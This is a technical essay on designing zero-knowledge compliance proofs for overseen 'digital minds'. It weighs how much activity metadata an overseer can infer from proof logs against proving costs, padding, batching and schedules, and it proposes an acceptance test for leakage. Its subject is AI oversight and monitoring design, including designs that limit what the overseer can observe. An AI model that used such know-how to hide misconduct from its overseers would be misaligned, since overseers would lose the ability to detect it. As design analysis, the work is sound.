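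They simulated the batching on recorded traffic, and results for services that already group tokens give reason for caution about relying on it. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six tokens at a time and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly 18, yet the projected attack could still identify 5 percent of the target conversations on either model without false alarms. The effect of injecting fake packets also varied by model. When the attack used only packet sizes, injection lowered its score against xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0 to 72.1 percent but did not lower it against Gemini 1.5 Flash.

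Chatbot providers have a reason to accept weak defences, because users want to see the words as the model writes them. In *NETECHO*, Zhang and colleagues note that sending tokens in large groups makes a service unpleasant to use, and they found full defences in only one of seven common set-ups. Nobody reads a compliance proof as it is generated, so a compliance regime can batch proofs far more heavily than a chatbot can batch tokens.

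#### NetShaper

Sabzi and colleagues use noise in a more disciplined way, with differential privacy. NetShaper collects outgoing data in a queue. At fixed intervals it measures the queue, adds a random number to the result and sends that many bytes. If the number is larger than the queue, dummy data fill the gap, and if it is smaller, some real data wait. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation

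σ = Δ × √(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Here Δ is the largest difference in queue length that the system should hide, ε is the permitted privacy loss, and δ is the small probability that the loss exceeds ε.

For a mind's daily number of episodes, with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the formula gives σ = 5.3 × Δ. Hiding whether one particular episode took place requires noise of about five episodes, which distorts the count only slightly. Hiding a drop from 100 episodes to 80 requires noise of 106 episodes, more than an average day's total, and would protect only a single day.

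With ε set to 1 for every five seconds, the losses add up to 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. A loss of 8.92 allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of about 7,500, so the formal guarantee gives little protection to a log that covers years.

In practice NetShaper did much better than its guarantee. A classifier that could identify unprotected videos with more than 99 percent accuracy failed even at an ε of 1,000. But this shows only that the noise worked against the classifiers available in 2023.

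NetShaper also added about a thousand times less traffic than sending at a constant rate, because the constant-rate version had to reserve capacity for 1,000 users at all times. A mind whose peak traffic is four times its average could save much less. Pooling is more promising because the amount of noise does not depend on how many users share a queue, so ten minds behind one NetShaper queue would need no more noise than one.

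NetShaper keeps differences from building up by discarding data that have waited too long. But a prover can't discard compliance proofs, so it needs enough spare capacity to clear any backlog in time.

### Why delay or dummy proofs are unavoidable

In *Anonymity Trilemma*, Das, Meiser and colleagues (2017) prove that a network for anonymous messages can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, little added delay and little added traffic. They assume an observer who can watch the whole network. Some systems achieve strong anonymity by holding messages until they have enough to mix, as a daily batch of proofs for a group of minds would. Others send many dummy messages, which is similar to filling hourly slots with dummy proofs.

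The theorem is about hiding who sent or received a message, but a compliance regime may also be meant to hide how active a known mind was. The theorem therefore applies most directly to a group whose members send separate proofs without names. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compares the theorem with three similar ones and finds that the minimum overhead depends considerably on what the network should hide and from whom, so the theorem can't give the exact overhead for a regime with different aims.

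The protection a delay gives also depends on how often people send messages. Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma*, a plain-language account of the research, explains that a one-millisecond delay can easily mix a million messages sent within a millisecond, but even a full second gives poor protection when people send only a few messages a second. Ten minds with 100 episodes each a day produce one proof every 86 seconds on average, so without dummy proofs a mixer would have to wait more than 14 minutes to collect ten.

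The first version of the theorem did not cover systems whose users cooperate to hide one another. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) shows that such cooperation can give better anonymity than the original result predicted, but concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "User Coordination is not enough". A compliance authority could at least make coordination easy by setting the same deadline for every mind.

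## Choose a design and price it

Padding and fixed schedules multiply the prover's work, so the amount they add depends on how much work a proof takes without them. The best guide to that baseline is how long current systems take to prove what a language model computed.

### What proving costs now

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects published proving costs, which range from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Two of these costs can serve as high and low estimates for the digital mind in the running example. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. That is about 0.39 GPU-seconds per token. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, a newer GPU. That is 0.019 GPU-seconds per token, close to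 the speed assumed in the running example.

At zkLLM's rate, proving the mind's million tokens a day takes 390,000 GPU-seconds, or about 4.5 GPUs running all day. At Attestable's rate, it takes 19,000 GPU-seconds, or 5.3 GPU-hours. The table adds the multipliers for a fixed schedule and for full padding. The rent assumes $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price implied when *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts a 92.5-second proof at 6.4 cents.

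| What the prover does | Work compared with no padding | At zkLLM's rate | At Attestable's rate | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proves only the real episodes | 1 | 4.5 GPUs all day | 5.3 GPU-hours a day | $99,000 or $4,800 |
| Fills a fixed schedule at four times average use | 4 | 18 GPUs all day | 21 GPU-hours a day | $395,000 or $19,000 |
| Pads every episode to the maximum | 10.2 | 46 GPUs all day | 54 GPU-hours a day | $1 million or $49,000 |

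#### How far to trust these numbers

All these figures are for proving that a model ran correctly. A compliance proof also has to show that the computation obeyed a rule, which adds to the figures. Checking addresses against an approved list should add little. If the rule is a classifier that reads the whole record and has a tenth as many parameters as the mind, it might add about a tenth.

The estimate based on zkLLM may be too low. When Xia and colleagues ran a public version of the software on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, one layer took 47.8 seconds. All 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes, 1.9 times the published time for the larger model. At that speed the mind would need 8.6 GPUs instead of 4.5.

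Attestable's figure is hard to check. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable calls its benchmarks "alpha results" and has not named its proof system, so outsiders cannot assess the system's security. But two documented systems reach similar speeds. Solberg's prover, Sable, takes 0.023 seconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on an H100, for a model that uses 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters on each token.

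Neither could run a compliance regime as it stands. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's secret parameters. A mind that sent 100 proofs a day would reach that number in 200 days. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a compiler that could fix this by adding zero knowledge to proof systems of this general type, with about 3 percent more proving work.

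FlashProve is already zero-knowledge, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token window. Its commitment to the model's parameters can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 windows to a batch, the mind would reach this limit in 46 years, or in less than 12 if a fixed schedule quadrupled the number of windows. A long-term regime would need a plan for replacing the commitment.

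Long episodes are also a problem because Attestable's prover accepts at most 16,000 tokens, and Solberg tested Sable up to 16,384. If the mind's episode lengths follow the exponential distribution used earlier, about a fifth are longer than that. Proving also takes more work per token as the text grows, because a language model compares each token with those before it. In Sable, these comparisons are about half the work at 16,384 tokens. Extrapolating to the mind's maximum of 102,400 tokens gives about 3.6 times as much work per token as at 16,384. Full padding could therefore cost several times more than the table shows, unless the mind handled each episode as a series of shorter texts.

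Batching, however, saves work. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a rival way to verify AI output, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove a single window. In batches of 24, FlashProve's rate of 111 tokens a second works out to 9.2 seconds per window. A prover that handles each short episode as soon as it ends would lose much of this saving.

The choice of proving software can matter more than any padding scheme. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapted the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 for a general-purpose proof system. Proving one matrix multiplication for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds (about 57 hours), and every layer of the model has many of them. The prover ran mainly on a CPU, and a GPU version should be much faster.

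### Four complete designs

The simplest design sends a proof after each episode, with the rule set visible and a size limit rounded up to a power of two. A padded version also pads the computation up to that limit. A daily batch covers all of the day's episodes with one proof and one unchanging statement, padded to 16,000 units. The last design sends a proof every hour, busy or idle, and hides which rules applied.

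| Design | Proving work at zkLLM's or Attestable's rate | Most that a day's log can reveal | Longest wait before a violation shows | What the overseer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof per episode | 4.5 GPUs, or 5.3 GPU-hours a day | 1,861 bits, or 2,515 if the overseer can time the prover | About half an hour | Only the content of episodes |
| Padded to powers of two | 6.5 GPUs, or 7.6 GPU-hours a day | 1,861 bits | About half an hour | The exact length of episodes |
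| Daily batch | 7.2 GPUs, or 8.4 GPU-hours a day, plus merging | 0 bits, or 7.7 if the statement gives the number of episodes | A day, plus the time to finish the proof | Working hours, kinds of task and same-day warnings |
| Fixed schedule with hidden predicate | 18 GPUs, or 21 GPU-hours a day, plus hiding the rules | 0 bits while no proof is missing | Four hours | Working hours and kinds of task |

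The waits are based on Attestable's rate and start from the end of the episode. The four hours are one hour until the slot closes plus three spare hours before the proof is due. The zeros hold if the prover is honest, the system is truly zero-knowledge and the overseer can't observe the machine.

Padding to powers of two hides nothing more from an overseer who sees only the log, because the log already shows the size limit rounded to a power of two. The extra 44 percent protects only against someone who can time the prover. When Scaramuzza and colleagues proved the output of five image-recognition models with between 0.4 and 3.5 million parameters, every proof took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds because their tool, ezkl, had padded all five circuits to the same power of two.

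A daily batch hides far more information for little more work. At the speed estimated earlier, merging 100 proofs adds 48 minutes, or about twice that if dummy proofs always bring the number up to 200. A daily batch looks like the best choice wherever a firewall or similar safeguard already blocks violations as they happen.

If the authority needs warnings on the same day, the fixed schedule takes about two and a half times as much proving time as the daily batch. If every real or dummy episode needs its own outer proof, hiding the rules adds roughly two hours of proving a day, at the 17 seconds per proof measured for private payments. At Attestable's rate, the total would be about 23 hours a day on a single GPU.

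Using a private machine saves more than any of these choices, because the prover can wait instead of padding. Either schedule then takes about 5.7 GPU-hours of proving a day, plus merging and hiding the rules.

#### Proving only a sample

Committing to every episode but proving only a random sample takes less compute. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured this with a small statistical model. A full proof took 594 milliseconds, but proving only one run in 100 cut the average to 5.7 milliseconds per run. For the mind, proving one episode in 100 would take about three GPU-minutes a day at Attestable's rate.

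This works for rules about frequent behaviour but not for rare disasters, because a single violation would escape detection 99 times out of 100. A mind would have to break the rule 69 times for detection to become more likely than not.

Sampling also affects privacy, because the mind has to keep complete records until it learns which episodes it must prove. A thief could learn far more from those records than from the log. The records may also be large. Xia and colleagues cite a system for checking the training of a 14-billion-parameter model that stores at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The sample should be drawn from a public source of randomness after the mind has committed to its records, so that an overseer can't choose to ask about a particular episode, such as the one at 02:10.

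### What metadata the overseer may keep

The overseer has a serious argument against a log in which every entry looks the same. A predicate tests only for misconduct that somebody anticipated, so if a mind does something dangerous that no rule covers, unusual activity may be the only warning.

The amount of computation a mind uses could be especially informative. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that AI systems become more capable when they spend more computation on a task, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, and that laws aimed at training miss this. An overseer might therefore want to know whether a mind had tripled its activity, even if every episode followed the rules. After an accident, investigators would also want to know when the mind was active.

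The first argument against keeping such data is that it would lead to false alarms. Suppose a mind does something seriously wrong on one day in 10,000, and an alarm for unusual activity goes off on half of those days and on 1 percent of ordinary days. Only about one alarm in 200 would be correct. An innocent mind would come under suspicion three or four times a year, and each investigation could expose more of its private life than the log did.

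The log is also more intrusive than the records AI regulators usually ask for. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

Both arguments get stronger as an observer can infer more from metadata. Classifiers good enough to detect misconduct that nobody described in advance will probably also be good enough to build a profile of the mind. If classifiers can't distinguish harmful episodes from harmless ones, the log is of little use to the overseer, so the overseer can't defend keeping it by saying that it reveals almost nothing.

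Much of what the overseer wants is available without a log. A limit on computation can be a predicate like any other, and a daily batch already contains one, since a proof with a capacity of 16,000 units shows that the recorded activity did not exceed that amount. (It says nothing about a copy of the mind running elsewhere.)

To support investigations, the prover could include a commitment to the exact times and lengths of the day's episodes. The overseer could not read them, but after an accident an independent body could order the mind to open the commitment for a particular day. After, say, 90 days, the mind would delete the information needed to open it. The overseer would still be unable to search everyone's records for patterns nobody had thought of, because any design that allowed this would also let it build profiles.

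The overseer could reasonably keep the result of each proof, a record of any missing proofs, and the commitments. To get any other data, it should have to name the kind of misconduct the data would reveal and show on test data how often an alarm based on it would be right.

### Who should pay

If each mind or its owner pays, only some can afford privacy. Moving from a proof per episode to the fixed hourly schedule adds about $14,000 a year in rent at Attestable's rate and almost $300,000 at zkLLM's. Even the simplest design could take most of a mind's budget, because Solberg found that proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A mind with little money would have a strong reason to accept tight size limits and visible rule sets.

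Privacy also protects its buyers less when it is optional. If only a few minds send identical hourly proofs, that choice suggests they are rich or have something to hide. The regime should therefore require the same design for everyone, which makes it harder to avoid deciding who pays.

There is a good argument for making the authority pay, since it demands the proofs and would then have a reason to drop rules that achieve little. But it might also choose the cheapest design, so the law would first have to set a minimum level of privacy. The authority should pay every mind the same amount, because invoices for the GPU-hours each mind used would reveal how much it had computed, which the padding was meant to hide.

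A levy on everyone who operates digital minds could fund these payments. The same organisation could reduce the bill by pooling minds, because they are rarely all busy in the same hour. If ten similar minds work independently and share one hourly proof, they need capacity for about 1.75 times their combined average workload, instead of four times, to keep the same chance of overload. The GPU time needed per mind falls from 21 hours a day to about nine. But the minds would have to trust whoever merges their work, because that party would see how busy each of them was.

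The overseer also has to spend time and storage on proofs, which gives it a reason to accept batches. *Maverick* cites about 21 seconds to verify one FlashProve proof, and Solberg gives the size of each proof as about 18.8 megabytes. At 100 proofs a day, each mind would require 35 minutes of checking daily and almost 700 gigabytes of storage a year. One merged proof a day should need far less time and storage.

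### An acceptance test

Before a regime starts, someone should test whether the chosen design hides what it is meant to hide. Scaramuzza and colleagues' auditing framework does not cover side-channel attacks, so a system could meet all the framework's requirements and still leak information through timing.

The tester can train and test a classifier on episodes that the mind has agreed to label. One set of records should contain exactly what the overseer would see: arrival times, sizes, statements, errors and missing proofs. A second set should contain what a network watcher would see. The distinctions tested should include those the regime promises to hide, such as idle or busy, medical or not, and short or long. Records from the same day should not appear in both the training and the test data, because the classifier may then merely recognise that day's conditions.

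The report should give the classifier's accuracy next to the score for guessing. The result is easier to interpret if the test uses equal numbers of each kind of episode. It should also give results for each mind separately, because a good average can hide one mind that the classifier recognises every time.

Two controls show whether the test works. The first is to shuffle the labels at random, which should reduce accuracy to chance. If accuracy stays higher, the classifier is exploiting a mistake in the test. The second is to switch off the padding and the schedule, which should raise accuracy well above chance. Otherwise, the classifier is too weak for its failure on the protected system to be evidence that the protection works.

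The classifier should be tested on whole weeks and months of proofs as well as on single ones. In the earlier example, where 30 or 25 percent of proofs were sent at night, depending on the trait, a classifier given one proof identifies the trait correctly at most 52.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. In a test with 1,600 entries, a result that close to chance could be luck. But a month's log contains 3,000 proofs, and if these are independent, counting the ones sent at night gives the right answer about 99.9 percent of the time. Real logs of that length take a long time to collect, so the tester may have to assemble some of them from shorter recordings.

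The authority should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. For a daily batch or a fixed schedule, the mark can be strict, because every entry should have the same statement, size and release time. Any accuracy that stays above chance when the tester repeats the test with new episodes points to a fault. If a design deliberately leaves something visible, the authority has to decide how much accuracy to tolerate over a month and over a year.

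The tester should repeat the test after any change to the prover, its compiler, the hardware, the rules or the schedule, and after any retraining of the mind. Part of this can be automatic. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework, every proof includes a hash of the compiled circuit, the model's parameters and the lookup tables, so changing any of them changes the hash. The overseer's software could reject proofs with a new hash until the test results for that version are published. New hardware doesn't change the hash, so the operator would have to report it.
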